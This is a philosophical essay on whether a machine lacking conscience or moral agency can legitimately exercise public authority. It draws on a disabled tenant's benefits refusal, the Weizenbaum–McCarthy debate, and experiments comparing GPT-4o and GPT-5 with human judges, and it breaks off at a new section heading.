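# Whether a machine without conscience or moral judgement can legitimately exercise public authority

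## The terms and the argument

Public authority is the power of a state body or official to make decisions that bind people, such as court judgments, tax demands and refusals of benefits. Governments now use computer systems in much of this work, and Albania has given one the title of minister. Most critics object to decisions that are biased, mistaken or unexplained. Some philosophers would object even if all those faults were fixed, because they hold that only a moral agent may exercise authority over people. A moral agent is a being that can grasp moral reasons, act on them and bear responsibility for what it does. On this view, if machines are not moral agents, they may not judge, tax, punish or govern, however good their decisions are.

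The objection is easiest to examine in a case where the decision is otherwise sound. A disabled tenant, for example, applies to a public agency for help with the rent. The rules exclude anyone whose "available savings" exceed a limit. The tenant has more than that in the bank but is keeping the money for a new wheelchair. A machine reads the bank statements, the rules and past cases, finds that money kept for such a purchase still counts as available, and refuses the claim in a letter that states the rule and the sum. No official looks at the file. The refusal is correct, since any competent lawyer would read the rules the same way.

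Machines can already reach correct decisions of this kind. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) tested the language model GPT-5 on a legal dispute from an earlier experiment with professional judges. GPT-5 reached the legally correct outcome every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time. "Correct" meant only that the ruling followed the law. *Judge AI* (2026), an earlier paper by the same team, cautioned that human judges can depart from a rule when following it would produce a bad result, so following the rules more faithfully may not make a better judge. The tenant's case leaves that doubt open, since the refusal is assumed to follow the rules, whether or not they are good ones. *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges?* (D'Amato, 1977) similarly supposes that someone has found an algorithm that settles even the hardest cases under existing law, and then asks what people would lose or gain if computers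 decided them all.

### Power, authority and decision

The machine plainly affects the tenant's life, and the first question is what kind of relation this is. Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, defines power over someone as, at a minimum, the ability to get that person to do what they otherwise would not do. An agent can exercise power by changing how well another person's life goes, changing their options, or influencing their beliefs and desires. The refusal makes the tenant poorer and may force a choice between the rent and the wheelchair, so it fits the first two descriptions. Lazar also measures power by how deeply it affects people, how much of their lives it affects and how many people it reaches. One system that settles every claim in a country reaches far more people than any single caseworker.

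Authority is more than power. A burglar who empties the tenant's account has power over the tenant but no authority to settle what anyone owes, which is what the agency claims to do in its letter. In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, Moor (1979) distinguishes the ability to make a decision from the standing to make it, noting that many people could competently make a United States president's decisions but only one person at a time holds the office. Similarly, a machine's skill at benefits law gives it no authority over the tenant. Somebody has to confer that authority, and a statute could do so.

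Whether this authority is legitimate is a separate question. Legitimate authority is authority held by right, and philosophers mean one of two things by this. Either the body may permissibly use its power, or the people subject to it ought to comply, even when they believe a particular decision is wrong. If the machine's authority fails by the first standard, the agency acts wrongly in letting it refuse the claim. If it fails by the second, the tenant has no duty to treat the letter as final. The tenant is not entitled to the money in either case, because the rules still exclude the claim. The tenant would be entitled to a fresh decision by a person, who would refuse again if they applied the rules correctly. The machine's authority is not made legitimate by the tenant accepting the letter or by most citizens trusting the system, since people have obeyed and trusted many authorities that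 had no right to rule.

How far the objection applies also depends on what the machine does. It may only advise, flagging the savings for a caseworker who weighs the point and signs the letter. It may carry out a human decision, printing the letter and closing the file after the caseworker has refused the claim. Or it may decide, as in the tenant's case, where the output is the refusal and nobody considers the claim before or after. In practice these roles overlap. If a caseworker signs four hundred recommendations a day without reading them, the machine is effectively deciding. And where the law consists of a formula, a program that computes it arguably only carries out what the legislature decided.

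Lazar distinguishes a tool from a system that exercises power by asking who has control. If a system only applies rules that people wrote into it, it may be just a tool, and the people who installed it hold the power. If its behaviour comes from its own learning, and it runs at a speed and scale that its operators cannot effectively control, perhaps the system itself exercises power. The tenant's machine is closer to the second case, because it had to infer what "available" covers from patterns in past cases.

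Moor holds that machines can make decisions. He distinguishes a narrow sense of deciding, arriving at a course of action, as a coin toss can do, from a broad sense that includes investigating and evaluating the options. His example of the broad sense is Arthur Samuel's draughts program, which looked a few moves ahead, scored the resulting positions, adjusted its scoring through play and eventually beat a champion. Moor also denies that deciding has to be conscious, since drivers make complicated choices in heavy traffic while thinking about something else. Lazar similarly says that the conditions for exercising power differ from those for being a moral agent or being conscious. If they are right, a machine without a conscience can have power over people and make decisions about them, so the objection to machine authority has to concern the machine's right to do so.

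### Moral agency and awareness

*Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers* (Alrawashdeh, 2023), a short essay defending the objection, takes its account of moral agency from the philosopher P. F. Strawson. On this account, moral agents are the beings towards whom attitudes such as resentment and gratitude can be appropriate. It can make sense to resent a person who throws a punch, but not a cat that bites. Alrawashdeh holds that moral agents, unlike other beings, understand moral reasons, which is why animals, children and (more controversially) psychopaths do not count as moral agents.

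Conscience is the narrower capacity to judge one's own acts as right or wrong and to be moved by that judgement. A person can have a conscience and ignore it. An official who refuses claims unread to get home early may well have one, and is still a moral agent, which is why the tenant could blame that official. The claim that only a moral agent can legitimately exercise public authority (the moral-agency requirement) is therefore about what a decision-maker is capable of, and an official can meet it while behaving badly.

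What these capacities involve depends on which of two senses of "aware" is meant. Functional awareness is having and using information about oneself, others and the consequences of one's acts, whether or not one feels anything. Experienced awareness is felt, so there is something it is like to have it, as there is to be cold or ashamed. The agency's system could have a good deal of functional awareness. It might hold a record that the claimant uses a wheelchair, a forecast that refusal will lead to rent arrears and a log of its own past errors, and use all three to adjust its behaviour. None of this would show that the system feels anything. People usually have both kinds of awareness together, so they rarely need to separate them when they say that an official "was aware of" the tenant's hardship.

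### The argument in steps

With these terms the objection becomes a short argument.

1. Legitimate authority over people requires a moral agent.
2. Moral agency requires awareness of oneself, of others and of the consequences of one's acts.
3. Machines lack that awareness.
4. So no machine can legitimately exercise public authority.

Premises 2 and 3 together imply that machines are not moral agents, and the conclusion follows from this and premise 1. The argument is valid if "awareness" means the same thing in premises 2 and 3, but much of its appeal comes from shifting between meanings.

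Suppose the term means functional awareness throughout. Premise 2 is then hard to deny, since nobody can act on moral reasons without information about whom an act affects and how. But premise 3 becomes a weak empirical claim about particular systems, because a system that tracks claimants, predicts what refusals will do to them and monitors its own errors has at least some functional awareness. A defender could reasonably insist on a richer functional capacity, such as recognising unprompted that a fact about the tenant matters morally, but engineers might be able to build a system that has it.

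Now suppose it means experienced awareness. Premise 3 looks stronger, although it depends on unsettled questions about consciousness, but premise 2 now needs an argument that grasping a moral reason requires feeling something. Alrawashdeh answers that people know torture is wrong partly because they have felt pain, and know killing is wrong partly because they are conscious and understand what losing that would mean, whereas a computer's knowledge of the same facts would be superficial. This answer has some merit, but the experience required cannot be too specific, because a caseworker who has never used a wheelchair or fallen behind with rent can still see why the refusal hurts. It must be a general experience of pain and loss, which the caseworker has and the machine (on this assumption) does not. It remains open whether such experience is part of understanding moral reasons or only how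 human beings happen to reach that understanding.

Premise 1 also changes, though less visibly. If moral agency needs only functional awareness, the moral-agency requirement is that whoever rules people can recognise and respond to reasons, and it is fairly clear why the tenant would want that. If moral agency needs experience, there must also be something it is like to be the decision-maker. Defenders of this stronger requirement must then explain what the tenant would be missing if a machine recognised every relevant reason, responded to each correctly and felt nothing.

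Premise 3 has to cover every machine that anyone could build, because the conclusion is that no machine can legitimately govern. Showing that no existing machine has the needed awareness would establish only that no existing machine may govern. Alrawashdeh first says that computers can never be moral agents, then adds the condition "unless we can build a computer" that is conscious and feels pleasure, pain and emotion. With that condition, the argument rules out only machines that lack these capacities, and it leaves open whether every possible machine lacks them.

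### Weizenbaum and McCarthy

Two computer scientists had an early version of this dispute in 1976. John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence research who worked at Stanford, had asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer. Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT called even asking this question "a monstrous obscenity" in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason*. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning users' statements back into questions, and he was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. He objected that computers would reach judicial decisions "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept" (quoted in Berry, 2023, *The Limits of Computation*), though he did not deny that they could make such decisions or that some might be correct.

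In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), Weizenbaum repeats that he can see no limit to the intelligence a computer might in principle attain. But he argues that because a computer learns about the world through a different history from a human being's, its intelligence must stay alien to a certain range of human affairs. McCarthy (1976), in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, counters that people who cannot see, hear or speak experience the world very differently, yet those who overcome these handicaps arrive at an outlook surprisingly like everyone else's. The example shows that understanding can survive large differences in experience, but it shows less about machines, because people without sight or hearing still have bodies, pain, families and a need to eat. Ten years later, in *Reply to Weizenbaum*, McCarthy (1986) still set no limit on how much understanding of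 human beings a program could contain.

Others rejected the inference from "alien" to "forbidden". *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book* (1976), a memo that a member of MIT's AI laboratory sent to McCarthy, accepts that a cultural gulf could make a computer an unsuitable judge, but treats this as a technical finding, not a moral one. Moor points out that a well-informed outsider, such as a foreign doctor, can make decisions competently. He also asks what Weizenbaum meant by "bases". If Weizenbaum meant a computer's internal workings, people routinely trust human experts without knowing theirs. If he meant the justifications a computer could offer, these might conceivably be excellent, ranging from detailed precedent to a theory of justice, and people could assess them on their merits.

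Moor's reply counters the claim that the bases must always be unacceptable, but Weizenbaum also made a more cautious claim. He goes on to say, in a passage that Berry (2024) reproduces in *Judging Computation*, that the limits on using computers are ethical, and that since nobody now knows how to make computers wise, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". This excludes machines only until somebody builds a wise one, rather than permanently, as "always and necessarily" does. The two claims need different support, and an empirical survey of what machines can do is relevant only to the cautious one.

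Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, set out the book's argument in steps: it is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons; computers can never fully understand human problems; so it is wrong to set computers to tasks that call for understanding and empathy. Buchanan doubted the first premise, because people sometimes want anonymity, as they do when they vote. A benefits claimant might likewise prefer an office that sees only the figures. Weizenbaum's response to McCarthy offers a possible answer. He writes that a surgeon has to keep a psychological distance while cutting, but should still hold on somewhere to the perception of the patient as a whole person. By that standard, a caseworker may treat a claim as arithmetic while remembering the person who made it. A machine without experienced awareness arguably cannot meet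 this standard, because it never had such a perception.

### Grounds for the requirement and ways to resist it

Weizenbaum conflated several reasons for not letting machines serve as judges, and defenders of premise 1 do better to separate them. The first is about judgement, since anything without a sense of right and wrong will sooner or later make bad decisions about people. The second is about answerability, which means being able to give one's own reasons for a decision, hear objections and accept blame. Weizenbaum had this worry by 1972, when he wrote, in a remark Berry also quotes, that "no human is any longer responsible" for the machine's output, so that nobody has any basis for challenging it. The third is that officials act in the public's name, which only a being able to adopt the public's purposes as its own reasons can do.

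The correct refusal is a harder case for some of these grounds than for others. It is hardest for judgement, because the decision was right. Anyone defending that ground has to say that the machine will fail in other cases, or that a conscientious official would have seen a reason to look for an exception. Buchanan doubted that an appeal to conscience offers much protection, because we do not know what another person's conscience says and so do not necessarily feel safer for knowing that they consulted it. Only some parts of answerability apply to right decisions as well as wrong ones. Alrawashdeh argues that victims need to be able to accuse whoever wronged them, and that accusing a computer is almost as absurd as accusing a heart attack of violating the right to life. But the tenant has suffered no error that would call for blame, so the argument from answerability must rest here on giving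 reasons and hearing objections. Acting in the public's name is the only ground unaffected by whether the decision was correct.

Opponents can resist the argument at premise 1, at premise 3 or by narrowing its scope. Those who deny the requirement hold that good decisions can be enough. Moor regards computer decision-making "instrumentally", asking in each situation whether a machine or a person would better serve people's goals and values. Such a view could rest on Joseph Raz's service conception of authority, on which authority is legitimate when following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. Those who deny that machines fail the requirement appeal to accounts of moral agency that require only functional capacities.

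Alrawashdeh gives the narrower response, defending the requirement but applying it only to some decisions. A moral agent must make original decisions, such as writing the rules of a sport, but a machine can make derivative ones, such as refereeing under those rules, if they trace back to a person willing to take responsibility. Suppose a nurse follows a hospital's guidelines and places a young woman with chest pain low in the queue, and she has a heart attack while waiting. If the guidelines were flawed, the blame belongs to whoever wrote them. Alrawashdeh counts judges' decisions as derivative, so a machine could be given a task that Weizenbaum thought it obscene to give a computer. The machine's refusal of the tenant would be permitted too, unless working out what "available savings" means amounts to making a rule. Alrawashdeh concedes that the border between the two kinds is blurry, and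 a great many decisions in public administration could be classed either way.

Other writers set different limits on what machines may decide. *Judge AI* describes machines that would resolve low-stakes disputes by applying rules mechanically, subject to review by human judges. This proposal must specify whose stakes count, since a sum that is trivial to the agency may decide whether a tenant keeps their flat. Moor thinks the only decisions computers should never make are those about what our basic goals and values should be, because there are no further goals against which to check the result.

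### A condition or a value

How much the argument forbids depends on how strictly one reads "requires" in premise 1. On the strict reading, there is no legitimate authority without a moral agent, and no gain in speed or accuracy can make up for the lack. On a weaker reading, having a moral agent decide counts in favour of a decision procedure, but other considerations can outweigh it. The conclusion that no machine can legitimately exercise public authority follows only from the strict reading, since the weaker one implies only that something of value is lost when a machine decides.

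Moor shows how easily an apparent condition can turn out to be a value to be weighed against others. He considers the maxim that computers should never make a decision that humans cannot override, then imagines that computers drive far more safely than people and that accidents soar whenever people intervene. He argues that there would then be a persuasive moral case for removing the override. The maxim expressed a real concern, but saving lives mattered more. Alrawashdeh's conclusion can be read the same way. It sets a strict condition, that computers should make decisions *only* when a person stands behind them, but the reason given is that responsibility is too important to sacrifice for efficiency. This reason weighs responsibility against efficiency and leaves open what should happen when something more important than efficiency is at stake.

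Suppose the agency's caseworkers take nine months over a claim and wrongly refuse one valid claim in ten, while the machine takes a day and wrongly refuses one in a thousand. If legitimate authority requires a moral agent, the machine's refusals are illegitimate whatever its error rate, and the agency must keep its caseworkers or otherwise put a person in charge of each decision. If having a moral agent is one value to be weighed against others, the agency has to judge how many wrongful refusals and how many months of waiting it should accept in order to keep a human decision-maker.

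## Whether sound judgement needs a conscience

Legislators write law in general terms, and officials apply it to people whose circumstances no legislator foresaw. Some of the terms are openly moral, as when a court has to decide whether a landlord acted reasonably or a parent neglected a child. A phrase like "available savings" can also raise a moral question, because someone has to decide whether the state should expect a disabled person to live on money they are saving for a wheelchair. The first argument for the moral-agency requirement is that such questions call for moral judgement, which a machine with no sense of right and wrong cannot exercise, so it can at most reproduce answers that beings with a conscience have given before.

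The claim that sound judgement needs a conscience could be a prediction that machines without one will get cases wrong, which better machines might refute. It could also mean that even a machine that never erred would not be judging, because it would reach its answers on the wrong basis. Philosophers developed both versions in a debate about autonomous weapons, and both also apply to courts and benefits offices.

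### Rules and what they leave out

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, wanted to explain what would be wrong with weapons that choose their own targets, however good the technology became. They begin from the principle that those who fight in a war should be moral agents. The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2015) sets out their opening argument like this:

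1. A machine can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, meaning that it reduces to an exhaustive list of principles.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. So machines cannot exercise moral judgement.

Purves and colleagues devote most of their effort to premise 2. John McDowell argued in 1979 that however subtle a moral code is, there will be cases where applying it mechanically strikes us as wrong. Jonathan Dancy goes further and denies that general principles are any part of moral judgement. Purves and colleagues add that philosophers who do believe in principles concede much of this. John Stuart Mill thought that every rule of conduct needs exceptions, and W. D. Ross, who listed basic duties, thought that only close study of a situation could show which duty prevails when two conflict. Premise 2 therefore has support well beyond Dancy's school.

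Immanuel Kant argued in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) that a rule does not settle which cases fall under it. If we add a second rule for applying the first, we need a third for applying the second, and so on. Kant concluded that judgement is a talent that people can practise but cannot learn from rules. A judge, he wrote, may know many fine legal rules and still stumble in applying them.

Premise 1 is weaker. Purves and colleagues rely on Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of artificial intelligence, who argued that computers must work from discrete instructions and that these could never capture the tacit knowledge people use to make decisions. Philosophical Disquisitions replies that this overlooks machine learning. The programmer of a learning system writes a procedure for finding patterns in a large set of sample cases, and writes no moral principles. Language models work this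 way, and so does the tenant's machine, which inferred what "available" covers from earlier decisions.

The argument needs "codifiable" to mean two different things. Premise 1 is true only if the word means that some computation could do the job. A learning system is codified in that sense, since it still runs on instructions. But the case for premise 2 supports it only if "codifiable" means that a person could state the principles and then apply them without further judgement. McDowell and Kant were discussing principles of that kind, and their arguments give no reason to rule out a computation, perhaps a very large one, that could sort cases as a sensible person would.

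To repair the argument, its defenders would have to say that judgement needs something no computation supplies. Purves and colleagues mention several candidates, including consciousness and practical wisdom, without choosing between them. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, call it plausible that robots will lack capacities indispensable to human moral decisions, such as empathy. These proposals may be right, but they are claims about minds and no longer rely on the point about rules.

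How well a learning system applies uncodified standards is partly an empirical question. Courts constantly ask what a "reasonable person" would do, a standard nobody has reduced to a list of rules. Researchers at Duke University compared chatbots' judgements of reasonableness with those of ordinary people. According to Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (2026), the chatbots did well in some areas and showed worrying trends in others. These findings are hard to reconcile with the view that machines can do nothing without explicit rules, but they don't justify letting machines judge reasonableness unsupervised.

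Even if machines cannot exercise moral judgement, they might still do less harm than people who can. Purves and colleagues distinguish empirical mistakes (missing a relevant fact), moral mistakes (weighing the facts wrongly) and practical mistakes (carrying out a sound decision badly), and they grant that machines may make fewer empirical and practical mistakes. Philosophical Disquisitions imagines a soldier of sound moral judgement who picks the wrong target 20% of the time, and a machine with no moral judgement that does so 5% of the time. It is hard to justify choosing the soldier. Similarly, an official's good conscience does not help people whose bank statements the official misreads.

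### Acting for the right reasons

Purves and colleagues also raise an objection that does not depend on error rates. They imagine two soldiers who kill only legitimate targets. One hates an ethnic group and joins a just war against its members for the chance to kill them. The other is a sociopath who takes no pleasure in harm but never treats harm to others as a reason against an act. Most people would be disturbed to learn that an army had recruited either man on purpose, and Purves and colleagues think this is because neither acts for the right reasons.

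Purves and colleagues also argue that a machine cannot act for the right reasons. One account of acting for a reason requires a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, while a rival account requires the agent to take some consideration as counting in favour of the act. They hold that artificial intelligence has no desires or beliefs and does not take anything as a reason. On their view, a machine that spares a surrendering soldier does not do so for the reason that he surrendered, even if it would otherwise have fired.

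The objection is meant to cover official acts as well as personal ones. Purves and colleagues argue that we still care about a police officer's intentions when the officer is carrying out official duties. This is their reply to the suggestion that soldiers' motives don't matter because soldiers act only as agents of the state. The tenant could similarly argue that they would have a complaint if a caseworker refused the claim out of contempt for disabled people, even if the refusal was correct.

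That complaint does not apply easily to a machine, because a machine has no contempt. The sociopath is a closer comparison, since his fault is that he lacks a conscience. Some of the unease about him surely comes from doubt that he will keep to lawful targets when nobody is watching, but Purves and colleagues have to set this doubt aside because they assume that the machine decides as well as a person would. The remaining objection is that whoever causes a death ought to see the death as a reason against causing it. Many people find this compelling about killing, but it is less clear that they would feel the same about a parking fine. A refusal of rent support is somewhere between the two.

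Purves and colleagues themselves treat the objection as only a *pro tanto* reason, one that always counts but that other reasons can outweigh. Their example is an improved landmine that can tell soldiers from civilians. The objection applies to this mine because it chooses its victims without having the right reasons, but not to an ordinary mine, which does not choose. They accept this odd result and add that the improved mine's ability to spare civilians would count as a moral improvement.

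### Correlations in place of reasons

A judge's motives may seem the wrong thing to examine, because judges are supposed to keep their feelings about a case private. In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) instead examines the basis of the decision. The argument is meant to hold even if machines turn out to be conscious and understand every word they produce.

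The argument starts from a thought experiment in which people appoint two creatures as judges. One is a Martian who knows the position of every particle in a deterministic universe and can therefore predict, word for word, what any human judge will write. The other is a "syntax monster" that can make the same predictions because it knows every statistical regularity in every text. Each rules that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings, exactly as a human judge would have ruled, and Tom asks why. The Martian can honestly reply only that particles were arranged so that a human judge would have printed those words. The monster can honestly reply only that certain patterns of characters tend to follow others. Neither reply addresses Tom's question, which is why he *ought* to pay.

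Ebrahimi Afrouzi calls Tom's question a normative inquiry, meaning a request for something that could justify the ruling, and argues that in any legal system worth having, a judicial decision must rest on at least an attempt to answer it. Current artificial intelligence, like the monster, bases its decisions on correlations, and greater accuracy will not change this, so its rulings will lack the required basis even when every one of them is correct. The objection does not apply to every job. A monster that replaced an economist would be no worse for relying on correlations, because the economist's forecasts rely on them too.

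Ebrahimi Afrouzi would say that the text of the tenant's letter played no part in producing the refusal, even though it states the rule and the sum and so looks like an adequate answer. On this view, the refusal came from a pattern in past cases, and the machine added the rule afterwards because letters of refusal usually contain one. (The legal scholar Eugene Volokh thinks that persuasive written reasons are enough, wherever they came from.) A person could review the case afresh and supply a real basis, but then the machine's ruling would have been redundant.

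The standard for human judges is very low. A judge who applies a statute like an automaton meets it, because "there is a rule that says so" is the right sort of answer to Tom, even if the rule is a bad one. Ebrahimi Afrouzi adds that a tyrant's whim would meet it too. This makes the argument hard to dismiss as a romantic view of judges, but it also gives the moral-agency requirement little support, because a tyrant can rule by whim without consulting a conscience. The machine supposedly lacks the capacity to decide on the basis of any rule or value at all, and a person can have that capacity without being moved by right and wrong.

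An obvious objection is that human judges think with neurons, and firing neurons do not justify anything either. Ebrahimi Afrouzi answers that neurons correspond to the electricity in a computer's circuits, not to its statistics. On this view, human reasoning emerges from the physical process without reducing to it, whereas an algorithm does reduce to the electricity. This answer depends on a disputed view of the mind, and it fits awkwardly with the claim to be neutral about consciousness, because Ebrahimi Afrouzi locates the justification that people can give "at the level of conscious human reasoning".

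"Based on correlations" describes how a system learned, and perhaps how it computes, but this may not settle whether it can apply a rule. Law students also learn partly by picking up patterns from hundreds of past cases, and nobody infers that they cannot do so. Ebrahimi Afrouzi would say that students come to grasp the rule as a rule, while the machine only predicts what people will regard as the correct answer. That may be true, but the thought experiment cannot establish it, because it assumes from the start that the monster can only make such predictions.

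### Seeing the person

Van Grunsven (2026), in *How AI-Adjudication Disrupts Law's Ability to Facilitate Moral Perceptual Progress*, argues that much of the moral work of judging happens earlier, in noticing the facts that matter, whereas both arguments so far treat judging as beginning once the facts are in. Van Grunsven draws on the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch, for whom seeing another person justly is a moral achievement that is never complete. We do it without effort when we feel that a child is shivering and fetch a blanket. We also fail at it constantly, and van Grunsven's main example is the long history of people misreading autistic behaviour as meaningless.

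On this view, moral perception lets a judge who meets a defendant notice something that no category in the file captures, which can stop the judge from applying a rule too broadly. Van Grunsven holds that a machine cannot perceive in this way, partly because doing so requires being affected by the other person. She bases this on enactivism, a theory in cognitive science that says only living things make sense of the world, because only they have needs that make anything matter to them. She acknowledges that the case for moral perception is less compelling to someone who thinks of the mind as a kind of computer.

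Human perception has a poor record, as van Grunsven also stresses. The Americans with Disabilities Act requires employers to make reasonable adjustments for disabled workers, yet employers won 92% of the court cases in the ten years after it took effect. Van Grunsven reads this as a sign that the way judges see disabled people can undo what a statute was meant to achieve, though the figure alone does not prove bias, since weak claims may have reached court more often than strong ones. Worries of this kind led some liberal US legislators to support the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984, which replaced much of federal judges' discretion with a grid so mechanical that officials wrote a computer program to apply it.

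Van Grunsven's most distinctive point is about how the law changes over time. Human judges grow older, change their minds and retire, and their successors see things that they missed. A system trained on past rulings continues their pattern. Engineers could retrain it, but someone would first have to decide which values to update and how to program the change. In cases like the tenant's, if caseworkers correctly refuse a hundred wheelchair claims, one of them may start to think that the savings rule is unjust and tell a superior. A machine could refuse the same claims without anyone in the agency questioning the rule. This gives an agency a reason to keep people looking at cases, although they could read just a sample.

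### Equity and mercy

An official who sees that a rule is about to cause an injustice may want to depart from it. Equity, in Aristotle's sense, is the correction of a law where it fails because it is general. Suppose the savings rule exists to stop people with spare money from drawing help they do not need. The wheelchair fund is not spare money, so an official with the power to make exceptions could pay the tenant's rent. Refusing would defeat the rule's purpose, and the legislature would presumably have allowed the payment had it thought of the case.

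Mercy differs from correcting a rule that gives the wrong result. Another claimant might hide savings on purpose and owe a fair and fully deserved penalty, then lose a child before the agency collects it. An official who waives the penalty out of compassion need not think that the rule gave the wrong result. The official gives up money that the state has every right to take.

Acts of equity seem to need a conscience most, but Kant thought they had almost no place in a court. His example in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) is a servant who agrees to a year's wages in a currency that loses much of its value before payday. The servant's complaint is fair, but the contract names a sum, and the judge has no definite basis for setting another. Kant therefore called a court of equity a contradiction and left such complaints to the "court of conscience", which cannot compel anybody. He allowed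 an exception where the crown would bear the cost, which may fit a benefits agency better than a judge settling a dispute between private people.

Kant was equally wary of mercy. He thought a ruler may pardon only offences against the ruler personally, because leaving crimes between subjects unpunished wrongs the victims. On both points, he wanted public decisions to depend on law that applies to everyone, not on what moves the person deciding.

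A Kantian judge would therefore keep compassion out of the ruling, much as a machine does by default. Kant would not necessarily have accepted a machine, since he held that even the strictest judge needs a power of judgement that rules cannot supply. But anyone who argues that judges need a conscience *in order to show equity and mercy* must first explain why judges should show them. Common-law countries long had separate courts of equity, and most states keep a power of pardon, usually outside the courts. Legal systems have evidently wanted some equity and some mercy, and have been careful about who provides them.

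### What happened when a language model heard an appeal

Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave 31 United States federal judges a simulated appeal based on a real war crimes case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The four versions of the appeal combined a sympathetic or unsympathetic defendant with a lower court decision that either agreed with precedent or went against it. The judges ruled for the sympathetic defendant more often, even though the defendant's character had no legal relevance to the appeal, and they gave precedent little weight. When Spamann and Klöhn repeated the exercise with law students, the students followed precedent more and were less swayed by sympathy.

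Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago gave the same materials to OpenAI's GPT-4o. *Judge AI* reports that, as with the students, precedent strongly affected the model's rulings and sympathy did not. Posner and Saran then tried to make it behave more like a judge by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and by telling it outright to take sympathy into account. *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Posner and Saran, 2025), a summary that another language model drafted and they edited, reports that GPT-4o sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but always set them aside as legally irrelevant.

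The 31 judges were split across four versions, with only about eight to each, so the size of the sympathy effect is uncertain. The result for machines is better supported. *Silicon Formalism* reports that other leading models also followed the law and disregarded the rest. Its main study used a different dispute, about which jurisdiction's law applied, and GPT-5 followed the law far more reliably than judges did. GPT-5 was as consistent in applying a flexible standard as a firm rule, while judges followed rules more often than standards. This matters for the argument about codification, because a machine that could only follow rules should have struggled with standards. But the dispute was technical, and using a standard to choose between two jurisdictions takes much less moral judgement than applying a standard of decent treatment.

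The students in the war crimes experiment had consciences, yet they decided much as GPT-4o did. Experience, confidence, or a professional habit of treating the law as flexible is therefore a more likely explanation than conscience for why the judges responded to sympathy and the students did not. So indifference to sympathy is not by itself a sign that a decision-maker lacks moral agency.

Whether that indifference is a defect is a separate question. Posner and Saran base their caution about strict rule-following on the comparison with students, reasoning that if experienced judges are better at the job, a machine that decides like a student is missing something. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that Posner made the same point in a 2026 lecture by asking the audience whether they would want law students to be judges.

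The experiment gives this suggestion only weak support. The judges were not showing equity, because a defendant's being likeable does not mean that the precedent gives the wrong result in the case. Nor were they showing mercy as it is usually shown, in the sentence or a later pardon. They were letting a defendant's character affect a question of law on which it had no bearing, and the next defendant, equally entitled to a correct ruling but harder to like, would have been worse off. Van Grunsven's worry about whom people find it easy to see makes this worse, since sympathy tends to go to those who already receive it. Judges also depart from rules for many other reasons, only some of them wise. In the choice-of-law study, they departed from the law without being moved by sympathy at all, and Posner said in his lecture that some of them had simply made mistakes.

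Indifference to sympathy was therefore a virtue in the decision that Spamann and Klöhn set. But an official with the power to make exceptions would be wrong to treat the wheelchair as irrelevant merely because the rule does not mention it. GPT-4o ignored sympathy even when told to consider it, which is a slight cause for concern, although prompt instructions are a weak test of what a system could learn to do. A better experiment would vary a fact that ought to matter, such as what the savings are for, and test whether the machine responds to it while still ignoring the claimant's charm.

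The results also complicate Ebrahimi Afrouzi's account. If artificial intelligence only predicted what human judges would decide, GPT-4o should have favoured sympathetic defendants as the judges did, especially when Posner and Saran asked it to predict a panel's ruling. It followed the precedent instead. Posner's explanation is that these systems learn the "official story" of law from published opinions, which leave out judges' actual motives. In that case the machine would still be predicting, but it would be predicting legal reasoning as judges present it, which is closer to following a rule than Tom's question is to the Martian's particles.

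The experiment suggests that judges' stated reasons are a less reliable guide to their decisions than Ebrahimi Afrouzi's contrast implies. Spamann and Klöhn found that the judges' written explanations did not mention the defendant's character, though it had influenced their rulings. Posner similarly objects that a machine's stated reasons may not be what drives its decisions. Ebrahimi Afrouzi could fairly reply that a judge's reasoning needs only some normative element, and that even unacknowledged sympathy might count as one. But a defendant would learn as little about the true basis of the ruling from reading the judgment as the tenant learns from the machine's letter.

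### If machines come to judge as well as people

The argument from rules was a prediction about what machines could not do, so it weakens with every case a machine decides well. A narrower doubt remains about unusual cases, where following a rule would cause an injustice nobody anticipated. An agency can test how a machine handles such cases, as researchers test moral competence in AI systems more generally, and it can send doubtful claims to a person. If machines came to handle unusual cases well too, the objection would fail.

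The argument from reasons does not weaken in this way, since Purves and colleagues and Ebrahimi Afrouzi all grant that the machine's decisions are as good as a person's. But it does not establish the moral-agency requirement. Purves and colleagues say that the lack of right reasons can be outweighed if machines are sufficiently better than people. Ebrahimi Afrouzi is stricter and would deny legal validity to a machine's rulings, yet describes the hard question for overloaded courts as what price "we are willing to put on normative rationales". (Ebrahimi Afrouzi's immediate answer is that governments could fund more judges, so that nobody has to choose between long delays and machines.) If normative rationales can be weighed against other values, they are not a strict condition on legitimate authority.

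It is also uncertain how much the machine's lack of moral reasons matters to the person affected. A conscientious caseworker could have thought hard about the wheelchair, then applied the rule and left the tenant just as poor as the machine did. Purves and colleagues would have to say that the caseworker still treated the tenant better. Their best evidence is the unease most people feel about a soldier who kills only the right targets but does not care that they die.

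## Whether people are owed a decision-maker who can answer to them

The second argument for the moral-agency requirement is that people are owed a decision-maker who can answer to them, so even a correct decision wrongs the person it binds if nobody can answer for it. If a caseworker refuses a tenant's claim, the tenant can ring the office and ask why money set aside for a wheelchair counts as available. The caseworker may defend the decision, admit doubts about it or apologise for a mistake. A machine could produce the same sentences, but it is doubtful that it would be answering for anything, since it may have no view of its own to defend and nothing to be sorry for.

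### Blame for a machine's mistakes

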